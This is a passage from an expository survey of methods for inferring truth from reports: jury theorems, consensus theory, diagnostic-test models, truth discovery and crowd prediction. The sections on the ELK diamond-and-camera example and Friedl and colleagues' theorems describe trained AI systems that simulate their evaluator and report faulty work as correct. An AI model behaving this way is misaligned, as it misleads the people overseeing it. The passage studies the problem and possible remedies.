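Reports contain more information if some speakers have checked the facts for themselves. Suppose three people follow the popular belief as before, and three experimenters are each right 80 percent of the time, whatever the popular belief is. Replies are coded as +1 and −1, as in the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo. The average product of two people's replies is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two followers and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for two experimenters. If all six people were responding to the same hidden variable, the average product for a follower and an experimenter would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the popular belief is true 80 percent of the time, the average product is instead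 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288. Dividing 0.288 by 0.48 gives 0.6, so the learner can infer that the two groups are responding to different hidden variables that agree on 80 percent of questions.

So the learner can sometimes discover the 80 percent, provided it knows that the experimenters respond to the world. The reports alone don't establish this, because three readers of a rival textbook that agrees with the popular one on 80 percent of questions would produce the same figures, and both textbooks could be wrong on many of the questions where they agree. The learner could also collect a different kind of data, such as speakers' predictions of each other's answers. The next section covers a theorem by Dražen Prelec that uses such predictions.

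### Jurors who see the same evidence

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting large groups. If each juror is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors rarely meet this independence condition, even if they never speak to one another. Suppose the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, which could mislead even a perfect reasoner.

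They also illustrate the dependence with an example. Suppose we know that the defendant is guilty and that the first ten jurors have all voted "not guilty". We would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If errors were independent given the truth, the first ten votes would not change what we expect from the eleventh.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, which takes the place of the belief in the popular-belief example. Each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that interpretation. The probability that its verdict is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

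Dietrich and List also work out how confident an observer should be after a verdict. Let *r* be the probability of guilt before the vote, *p*₁ the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and *p*₀ the probability that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous vote for guilt by a very large jury, the probability of guilt approaches

*r* *p*₁ / (*r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₀)).

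If *r* is 0.5 and both *p*₁ and *p*₀ are 0.8, this limit is 0.8, the same as in model B. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95 could not convict this defendant even if ten million jurors voted unanimously for guilt. In a very large jury, unanimity is also no stronger evidence than a majority of the expected size. If each juror interprets the evidence ideally 90 percent of the time, a 90 percent vote for guilt leads to the same limit.

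Other kinds of dependence are less damaging. Dietrich and List discuss earlier models in which some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to a common school of thought, but the truth still affects each vote directly. In those models, the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes are not too strongly correlated. Correlated errors therefore don't always limit what a crowd can find out, but they do when everything the speakers know about the question has come through one shared channel. For the chromosome count, that channel was largely a set of techniques that left the chromosomes crowded together. A thousand more biologists looking at the same slides would at best have agreed on how to read them.

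The frequency of such cases is an empirical question, but a later chapter, *Jury theorems*, concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is "incorrect in almost all real applications".

### Learners who doubt their sources

Dietrich and List take the reliability of the evidence as given, but a learner would usually have to estimate it. Enough data might correct a poor first guess. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that someone who reasons by Bayes's theorem will eventually find the truth, as long as they did not rule it out at the start and their signals are informative. Two people who see the same signals should then eventually agree.

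Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show how much this depends on knowing what the signals mean. In their main example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. If both people know that a signal matches the state 70 percent of the time, they will eventually learn the state, because the share of *a* signals will settle near 70 percent in state A and near 30 percent in state B.

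Now each of them has a slight doubt. Ines is 99 percent sure that signals match the state between 69.5 and 70.5 percent of the time. Jon is 99 percent sure that the figure is between 71.5 and 72.5 percent. Each gives a 1 percent chance that the signals are uninformative, in which case any long-run share of *a* signals is as likely in one state as in the other. Before seeing any signals, Ines gives state A a probability of one third and Jon gives it two thirds.

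If the share of *a* signals settles at 70 percent, Ines becomes practically certain of state A. Jon considers that share equally likely in both states, so he learns nothing from it and stays at two thirds. At 72 percent Jon becomes certain and Ines stays at one third. At 60 percent neither of them learns anything. Wherever the share settles, their final probabilities differ by about a third or more, although each was nearly sure beforehand that they would learn the state. They still agree on how often *a* will occur in future. If the signals are people's statements, two learners can therefore make identical predictions of what people will say and still disagree permanently about the world.

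The general formula in Acemoglu and colleagues shows why. In the long run

final odds of B against A = initial odds × *f*(B) / *f*(A),

where *f*(B) and *f*(A) measure how plausible the learner considered the observed share in each state. Endless data determine the share exactly, but the initial odds stay in the formula. How serious this is depends on the shape of the doubts. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in one standard family of cases lasting disagreement remains possible if the learner's probabilities for surprising shares fall off slowly, but not if they fall off as fast as the tails of a bell curve.

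In this setting, data can at least change a learner's view of its signals. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. Three articles in it would support a candidate's promotion, but 2,000 would make her doubt the journal's reputation. In the popular-belief example, no set of reports could change how likely a learner thinks model A is relative to model B, because both models give every set the same probability. A learner that starts out 90 percent sure of model A will always give a unanimous claim a probability near 0.98, and one that starts out 10 percent sure will always give it a probability near 0.82.

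### Recovering what a group believes

Sometimes researchers want to know the popular belief itself. Anthropologists, for example, ask people about their culture without knowing the answers or which informants know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, devised cultural consensus theory for this situation. It assumes that the same answers are correct for all informants, which Romney and colleagues describe as "whatever the cultural reality is", and that, given the correct answers, each informant responds independently of the others.

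Each informant has a competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to a question, and guesses otherwise. On true/false questions an informant is right with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/2, so *D* is the same quantity as the value *v* that the learner computed for Ada, Ben and Cleo. The estimates again come from a table of how often each pair agrees, but the hidden variable is now a culture's answer.

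Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with factual answers. They gave 41 students 40 true/false items of general knowledge, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers from the students' replies alone. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with those computed from the answer key. With only four students, two of them with low competence, it still recovered 37 answers.

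With all 41 students, the method misjudged only one statement, that an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which is false but which most of the students thought was true. The method gave almost every answer a probability extremely close to 0 or 1, so nothing in its output marked this item as doubtful. The shared mistake probably also made the students seem slightly more competent than they were. Their average competence was 0.54 when estimated from matching answers and 0.49 when estimated from the key, and Romney and colleagues attribute part of the difference to this question. The high score on the other items shows that the students' errors were mostly unshared, but not how the method would perform on a subject where many popular beliefs are false.

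The same paper gives an example of such a subject. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. Their answers fitted a single shared set of beliefs very well, with an average competence of 0.82, and the method classified every disease with a probability above 0.9999. Seventeen of the 24 said that polio is not contagious, which, with competences that high, was enough to classify it as non-contagious with near certainty. This correctly describes local belief, but polio does spread from person to person, so a doctor who gave the medically correct answer would have received a lower competence estimate.

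Romney and colleagues check the assumption of a shared set of answers. If one hidden variable explains who agrees with whom, a single factor should account for most of the pattern in the table of agreement between pairs. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the second for 8 percent. When 23 people from the town sorted the same diseases by whether they need "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold. Researchers can use this check to find out whether a consensus exists, but the contagion data passed it even though they included a medically wrong consensus on polio.

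### Is there a single answer?

On some questions, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken, and a model that assumes one hidden truth is wrong for those questions. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to model the labels that people attach to data for machine learning. In the first, each item has a single true label, and annotators miss it because the item is hard, they have a lasting bias, or they are tired that day. In the second, each annotator has their own correct answer. For example, two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, while each correctly applies a sensible standard.

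Chew and colleagues propose deciding between the two by having annotators judge one another's labels. Their statistical model divides the variation in these judgments among the items, the labellers, the judges, and particular pairs of labeller and judge. If most of the variation comes from the items, some items confuse everybody, and it is reasonable to assume one shared truth. If most of it comes from the labellers and pairs, there are probably groups of people who share an interpretation. Chew and colleagues expect most real tasks to be a mixture.

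Chew and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of model with 500 items on which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators explained their answers and reviewed the pooled answers two months later. When Chew and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the consensus label as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. They identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations, so a strong link is less surprising. When they instead counted an answer as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, differences between items almost vanished and differences between annotators were large.

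Such an analysis can give a researcher reason not to look for one truth about offensiveness. On factual questions, however, it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes, and neither can the check on contagion. If an error means a departure from the consensus label, a panel from 1950 that unanimously accepted 48 chromosomes would have made no errors. One hidden variable may explain the labels very well and still represent the popular belief rather than the truth.

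### The diamond and the camera

A similar ambiguity arises when a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People watch the forecast footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

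The predictor can forecast the footage correctly after such a plan only if its internal calculations in some sense reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which can use these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple scenes in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

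Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The predictor might, for instance, represent what is at every point in space. The translator would then find the point where the diamond is and check whether a person would describe it as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has computed and calculates what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

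If the people who label the simple scenes never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score. If they ever make one, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

They offer this as a counterexample to a training plan, so they only need to show that the bad outcome is possible. They do not argue that it is likely, and in 2021 they were optimistic about finding a solution. They consider two broad remedies. One is to collect data on which the reporters would answer differently. The other is to change the training so that it favours the direct translator even where the answers are the same.

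The second remedy is harder than it looks. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The human simulator uses only the plan and the footage, so rewarding the use of the predictor's other information should put it at a disadvantage. But a reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers. It picks at random one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the footage, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary a great deal but contain none of the predictor's information about the diamond.

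### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems. They describe a training environment as a graph of causes and effects that includes the facts, the system's answer and its score. An evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, makes a best guess at the right answer, and the system scores 1 for matching that guess and 0 otherwise. They call a system *robustly capable* if it gives the best-scoring answers however circumstances change. In one example, a weather reporter's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the score depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable reporter who knows about the fault will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from other readings.

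In the first theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose a system is judging computer programs, some of which have a timing fault that the system can recognise but the human engineer usually overlooks. The system is 95 percent sure that such a program is faulty and 80 percent sure that the engineer will pass it. On average, the answer "correct" will score 0.8 and the answer "faulty" 0.2.

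Occasional mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 10 percent of programs, the true answer is still the most probable label, so honesty gets the best score. The same holds if the engineer overlooks the timing fault only 40 percent of the time. For yes/no answers, honesty fails to get the best score only if the engineer is wrong more often than right on some kind of program that the system can recognise.

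Calling the resulting answers dishonest also requires showing that the system has learned enough to answer correctly. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt to show this. It implies that a system that performs almost perfectly under every change of circumstances must have learned an almost exact causal model of its environment. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on circumstances and the answer affects only the score. A real system that performs well but imperfectly might share the engineer's mistake.

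The second theorem assumes that the engineer labels every training program correctly, but would be wrong about some programs of a kind that does not occur in training. The training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that the strategy may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

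The proof relies on the ambiguity of the engineer's labels. A system that aims to match the engineer also gets a perfect score in training, so an indifferent strategy cannot exclude it.

Much of the second theorem is already contained in its assumption of indifference. If developers cannot rule out either system, it follows almost at once that they might get the wrong one. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no probability, so a training method could still produce honest systems 99 times out of 100. The first theorem is stronger because in its setting the simulator gets a better score and no honest system is among the best performers.

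### What would escape the theorems

The impossibility result covers strategies that depend only on the system's behaviour. If developers could read the system's beliefs from its activations, they could reward it for reporting those beliefs, even on questions whose answers they did not know. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on such methods as future work. This feedback would require a probe that distinguishes what the system takes to be true from what it expects the evaluator to think. A probe fitted to the engineer's labels could have the same ambiguity as the system.

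Developers could also try to make training favour honest systems over equally capable simulators. Real training procedures are probably not literally indifferent between the two, since they reach some solutions more easily than others. A preference for solutions that need less computation would help if translating the predictor's conclusions takes less computation than simulating a person, but would do harm if it takes more. Neither theorem shows which takes less.

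Better data would reduce the ambiguity. One engineer could plant subtle faults in programs, and the developers could use that engineer's records as labels instead of the verdicts of a colleague who has only read the code. A system that simulated the colleague would then score worse on the faults the colleague missed. But a system that simulated the engineer would still match the labels, so the ambiguity would remain wherever the engineer's records are wrong. It disappears only if the evaluator makes no mistakes in any situation the system might meet.

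Some of Friedl and colleagues' assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. Their mathematical model assumes that the evaluator understands correctly how the world works and makes mistakes only because it lacks observations, which they themselves call too optimistic. They also assume that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and colleagues treat translating between different descriptions of the world as a central part of the difficulty. Friedl and colleagues add that their results apply to systems that only answer questions, including the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues. The reply from Bengio and colleagues belongs with the proposals to add verified facts.

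### Feedback and text

A model trained on an evaluator's judgments scores best by always giving the answer the evaluator rewards most often. If the engineer passes a certain kind of program 70 percent of the time, the best policy is to answer "correct" every time, and the answers don't reflect the other 30 percent. By contrast, a model trained to predict a large body of text scores best by matching the whole distribution. If 70 percent of the passages that state the human chromosome count give 48 and 30 percent give 46, the model has to give each number its share of the probability.

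A body of text also has many authors. Some of them make independent errors, and some have made measurements that others have not, so the text may contain the kind of pattern that separated the experimenters from the followers of the popular belief. With a single evaluator, no such comparison between people is possible. Friedl and colleagues' theorems therefore don't carry over directly to a model that has only learned to predict text. The popular-belief example does apply to such a model, on every question where the truth affected the text only through what people believed.

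Feedback also acts directly on how a system answers questions, whereas learning to predict text does not settle how a model will answer when asked for the truth, because the same model can continue a textbook from 1950 and one from 1990, even where they disagree. A chatbot trained both ways may have learned from text to recognise timing faults in programs. If its graders usually overlook these faults, their feedback will reward it for answering that the faulty programs are correct.

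## Human raters and crowds checked against known answers

How well a method infers the truth from reports in practice depends on the errors real sources make. Researchers can test a method by giving it only the reports and comparing its conclusions with the correct answers. They have done this with quizzes, websites and, recently, language models. For many medical tests nobody has the correct answers, so statisticians also simulate patients whose true condition they have chosen.

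### Two tests and two clinics

A medical test's *sensitivity* is the share of sick people who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative. Doctors normally measure both against a reference standard, a better procedure that settles who is ill. Some infections have no reference standard, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives tuberculosis and influenza as examples.

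In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests, without knowing who is ill, by using both tests in two populations. One population gives only three frequencies for five unknowns, as with any two yes/no sources. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, the share of its people who are ill, as long as the tests work equally well in both populations. The total is then six frequencies for six unknowns.

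Suppose the first test is positive in 47.5 percent of patients at a city clinic and 13.5 percent at a village clinic, and the second in 37.5 and 11.5 percent. Let *v* be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same quantity as Ada's value in the earlier example. If the share of sick patients is higher in the city by *d*, then

*d* *v*₁ = 0.34 and *d* *v*₂ = 0.26.

If errors are independent, the covariance of the two tests in a clinic where a share *p* of patients is ill equals *p*(1 − *p*)*v*₁*v*₂. Suppose this covariance is 0.138 in the city and 0.050 in the village. Dividing both by 0.34 × 0.26 cancels *v*₁*v*₂ and leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the two clinics' shares. The result is about 1.56 in the city and 0.56 in the village, which gives two equations for the two unknown shares. Solving them gives 50 percent ill in the city and 10 percent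 in the village, so the tests have sensitivities of 90 and 70 percent and both have a specificity of 95 percent. The only other solution swaps the labels, so that 90 percent of the villagers are ill and both tests are wrong more often than right.

The method works only if the share of sick people differs between the two populations. If *d* is 0, the second clinic adds nothing, and *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analyses*, from an online guide to these models, warns that very similar shares can leave the model unidentifiable. The tests must also work equally well in both populations, which might not be true if villagers come to the clinic earlier in an illness than city patients do.

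### Tests that fail together

In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes derive the formulas for three tests and conclude that the estimates have no basis when errors are not independent. According to Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, one reason Pepe and Janes doubt independence is that most diseases vary in severity, and someone with a mild case may get a false negative on several tests at once.

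Mild cases can make it impossible to determine how accurate the tests are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, and each test is positive in 90 percent of the infected and 5 percent of the healthy. Now suppose instead that 300 are infected, but 100 of them so mildly that each test is positive in only 5 percent of them, as in the healthy. If errors are otherwise independent, every combination of results has the same expected frequency in both scenarios, however many tests are used. But each test detects 90 percent of infections in the first scenario and only 62 percent (185 of 300) in the second.

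Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied attempts to model the dependence between tests' errors. In one model, some patients are such clear cases that every test classifies them correctly, while errors on the rest are independent. In another, each patient has a hidden trait, distributed along a bell curve, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. According to a summary from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, the estimated error rates are sensitive to the choice of model, yet it is generally almost impossible to tell which model is right. One of the datasets they analysed, described in R Documentation's *dentistry*, consists of five dentists' readings of x-rays for early tooth decay. Five yes/no readings can form only 32 patterns, which leaves little room for two flexible models to differ.

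A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model describes the errors correctly. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues used simulations to show that the usual tests of fit have trouble detecting dependent errors. Even the division into sick and healthy may be an assumption. In *randomLCA* (2017), Beath compared models of four heart-attack tests. A model with a single group of patients, who vary by degree, scored better than the standard model with two groups, but Beath had to assume that there were at least two.

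Albert and Dodd advise researchers to report the range of estimates from several models, which is more honest than reporting one estimate. But the true value can lie outside that range. When Erosheva and Joutard fitted four models to large simulated samples that included patients whom every test classifies correctly, all four tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity.

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people, 1,000 times for each pattern of dependence between the tests. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but allowing for dependence that didn't exist reduced precision only slightly, so they recommend allowing for it. Treating one imperfect test as a perfect standard made the estimated specificity of the others at least 10 percent too low. They then reanalysed data from 320 patients with fever in Thailand, who had taken five tests for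 the bacterial disease melioidosis. The models again gave importantly different estimates of the tests' accuracy, but the true accuracies were unknown, unlike in the simulation, so nobody could tell which model was closest.

A few known answers help a great deal. *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) considers studies that apply the reference standard to some of the patients. According to NIH's summary, applying it to even a small percentage makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the example of the imaginary infection with three tests, about one in eight patients who test negative on all three is infected on the second account, and almost none on the first, so checking 40 such patients would probably settle which account is right.

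How well consensus identifies the truth also depends on the raters' skill. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) applied a consensus model to readings of elbow x-rays and compared its conclusions with follow-up data. When the raters were highly competent, the model accurately estimated both their competence and the diagnoses, even if their answers were biased.

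### Websites that copy one another

Computer scientists call the same problem *truth discovery* when the sources are websites or databases. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle that most methods use. A source is reliable if it often gives true answers, and an answer is probably true if reliable sources give it. Since neither is known at the start, the method first gives all sources equal weight and picks the answer with the most weight for each question. It then raises the weight of sources that agree with those answers, picks again, and repeats this until little changes. Dawid and Skene's method does this with probabilities.

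Li and colleagues illustrate the principle with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

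The first vote produces a winning answer for every birthplace except Gandhi's. Source 1 agrees with two of the five winning answers, while Sources 2 and 3 each agree with four, so Source 1 loses weight. In the illustration, truth discovery ends up selecting Source 2's answers for all six birthplaces, including Porbandar and Hawaii, and all are correct.

However, the table doesn't contain enough information to reach that result. If we swap Sources 2 and 3, and also swap the rows for Washington and Obama, the pattern of agreement stays the same. This pattern alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Source 2 to Source 3, though a reader who already knows where Washington was born has one.

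A longer list would probably break that tie, but it would not remove the effect of copying. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) gives an example in which four sources list the employers of four database researchers and only the first source is always right. TruthFinder, an algorithm from 2008, gives all four sources equal trust scores and gets one researcher's employer right. It lists Carey's employer as BEA, as two sources do, although the first source correctly lists UCI. Another algorithm, DEPEN, allows for sources that depend on each other and gets three employers right. But it still rates the fourth source above the first, though the fourth is right about only one of the three researchers it covers. The paper compared 12 algorithms, and none was consistently the most precise.

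In 2009, Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava introduced DEPEN, which uses shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. Two good sources will share many true answers even if neither copies, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources then give the same true answer on 64 percent of questions and the same false answer on 0.4 percent. If one copies half its entries from the other, these figures rise to 72 and 10.2 percent. A shared false answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 25, compared with only 1.1 for a shared true answer. With yes/no questions there is only one way to be wrong, so a shared false answer multiplies the odds by only 3.

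These methods identify shared mistakes by comparing answers with their current estimate of the truth, which works if the copiers are a minority. If the copiers are the majority, their answers become the estimate, and the methods count their shared mistakes as correct.

### Thirteen language models answer an exam

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested this failure on agents, which are programs that use a language model to answer questions. The test added a group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each of a set of school science questions. Once these agents were in the majority, the method that looked for shared mistakes got only about 46 percent of the questions right. Accuracy stayed at about 86 percent when the method was given information about which agents had a common origin and counted them as roughly one vote. It was about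 72 percent when the method had to infer the groups from how often agents agreed, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Her main experiment used 13 real agents built on five small open models. Six used Llama 3.2, the weakest of the five on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Four used the strongest, Qwen2.5. On 160 questions, a majority vote was right 62.4 percent of the time and the Dawid–Skene method only 50 percent. Dawid–Skene rated the Llama agents as reliable because they agreed with each other. It gave their most common answer on 98.8 percent of questions, and that answer was right 47 percent of the time. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same program was right 99.2 percent of the time and the majority vote 97.8 percent, much as the theorems predict.

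Counting agents that share a model as about one vote raised accuracy on MMLU to 71.6 percent without using known answers. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4 to 70.7 percent. But the correction helped because the largest group happened to be weak. Berti-Equille formed hundreds of smaller random pools from the same agents. On MMLU, the correction beat the majority vote in 98 percent of the pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost to it in 84 percent of the pools whose largest group was the most accurate. She tried two statistics for telling these cases apart without known answers, but over all the benchmarks together, neither did appreciably better than chance.

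The other benchmarks gave less encouragement. Two sets of school science questions showed no significant gain. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions, the majority vote scored 65 percent and the corrected vote about 59, although the difference was not significant. (The models had probably seen these benchmarks in training, which might have made their mistakes more alike.)

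Known answers helped more than any of this, but the benefit depended on how they were used. With 20 labelled MMLU questions, Berti-Equille picked the best single agent, which scored 80.5 percent on average, against 71.1 percent for the correction without labels. Giving the aggregation method the correct answers to between 1 and 20 percent of the questions hardly changed its accuracy on the rest.

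### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods compare answers across many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that works on a single question, because each person both answers it and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

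The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but when asked whether it is Philadelphia, most people say yes, perhaps because they know that Philadelphia is large and historic. In a model that Prelec and colleagues use, everyone starts from shared background knowledge that gives "yes" a 7/12 probability of being correct. In the model, 20 people in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 2 in 3 do because it isn't. People know these figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital.

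Each person treats their own impression as evidence. By Bayes's theorem, a yes voter is 2/3 confident of being right and a no voter 5/6. To predict the vote, they average over the two worlds. A yes voter expects a yes vote of

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7,

or 86 percent. A no voter gives only 1/6 probability to the world with the larger yes vote and expects

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7,

or 71 percent. The average prediction over the whole crowd is 81 percent, and the actual yes vote is 67. So "no" gets 33 percent of the vote when people expected 19, and the method correctly selects it.

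The comparison question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, the probability of "yes" given the background knowledge is 1/3. If Columbia were the capital, 2/3 of people would vote yes, and if it were not, 1/6 would.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
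| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, even if the crowd is infinite and everyone reasons perfectly.

Prelec and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Sort people by the evidence they hold. Let *f* be the share of the crowd in each group, and *c* the probability that the group gives to some answer *A*. As long as no group rules *A* out, there is a possible world in which *A* is correct and people vote exactly as observed, with the same confidence. In that world the probability of *A* before anyone consulted their own evidence is

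1 / Σ (*f*/*c*).

For the answer "yes" in the table, the sum is (2/3)/(2/3) + (1/3)/(1/6) = 3, whose reciprocal is 1/3, the starting probability for Columbia. For "no", the sum is (2/3)/(1/3) + (1/3)/(5/6) = 2.4, whose reciprocal is 5/12, the starting probability of "no" for Philadelphia.

### Why the predictions help

The second theorem is that the crowd will on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer to a yes/no question, unless everyone votes for it. The correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were false. People aren't sure which answer is correct, so their predictions lie between those two figures, and the average prediction falls below the actual vote.

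The theorem assumes a very large crowd of people who reason by Bayes's theorem, whose private evidence is independent given the truth, and who know how common each piece of evidence would be in either world. The last assumption is strong. It means that people's confidence is justified, which a plain list of votes can't establish, so the label swap doesn't arise.

Some departures do little harm. If people simply predict the vote in the world they think more likely, the method still selects the right answer. If they find the task too hard and predict an even split, the result moves towards the majority's answer.

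Other departures are more serious. Suppose 5 percent of people believe that the Moon landings were faked. The other 95 percent expect only 2 percent to believe this, and the believers expect 30 percent. The average prediction is 3.4 percent, which is below the actual 5 percent, so "faked" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The method fails here because a source misleads the believers and everyone else underestimates how many people trust it.

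Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can also defeat the method, as it can defeat a jury. If every biologist in 1950 had said that humans have 48 chromosomes and expected all the others to say the same, no answer would have been more common than predicted. If a few had counted 46 and said so, the result might have been different.

### Capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes/no judgments whose answers they knew, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. For 290 of these items, they had also asked people how confident they were. On those items, the method made 35.8 percent fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2 percent fewer than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, though that last difference could easily be due to chance.

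The gain varied with the subject. On state capitals the method removed 48 percent of the majority's errors. Those questions asked whether each state's most populous city was its capital, which makes it easy to mistake Philadelphia for Pennsylvania's capital, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions chosen at random. On 80 general-knowledge questions the reduction was only 14 percent, because people mostly predicted votes close to an even split, which gave the method little chance to overturn the majority. In another study, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 skin lesions that biopsies had already classified.

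Gallery professionals and students judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so someone who is unsure sensibly guesses low. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, which biases the verdict toward low prices. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method removed this bias by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 to about 25 percent.

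Similar attempts with language models have been less successful so far. Berti-Equille tested two recent methods that use statistics on how agents' answers relate to one another. She estimated these statistics from the answers, without asking the agents for predictions. On TruthfulQA, the methods scored 53 and 55 percent, significantly below the 65 percent scored by majority vote.

### Does ordinary text contain such predictions?

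Provenance, a second population and people's predictions each add information that a bare list of answers lacks, and each can improve on a majority vote. In every case, researchers needed known answers to find out when it had improved on the vote. A language model learns from text that nobody collected for identifying truth, so it matters whether the text already contains this kind of information.

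Ordinary text contains remarks about what other people believe. Someone who writes "most people think Philadelphia is the capital, but it's Harrisburg" has given both an answer and a prediction. In the ideal model, the minority's predictions alone would be enough, because each person's prediction errs in the same direction. But in the Philadelphia example, the no voters predicted that 71 percent would vote yes, and 67 percent did. A phrase like "most people think" is much too vague to show a four-point difference.

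Text also doesn't reliably show how many people hold each belief. People who hold a common belief seldom write it down, while those who reject it may write about it at length, and others copy what they write. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" introduce many false claims as well as true ones. A language model might still combine many such remarks into good estimates of what people believe and what they expect others to believe. Researchers would need questions with known answers to test whether comparing the two estimates leads the model to the truth.

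## Language models trained on text whose truth is controlled

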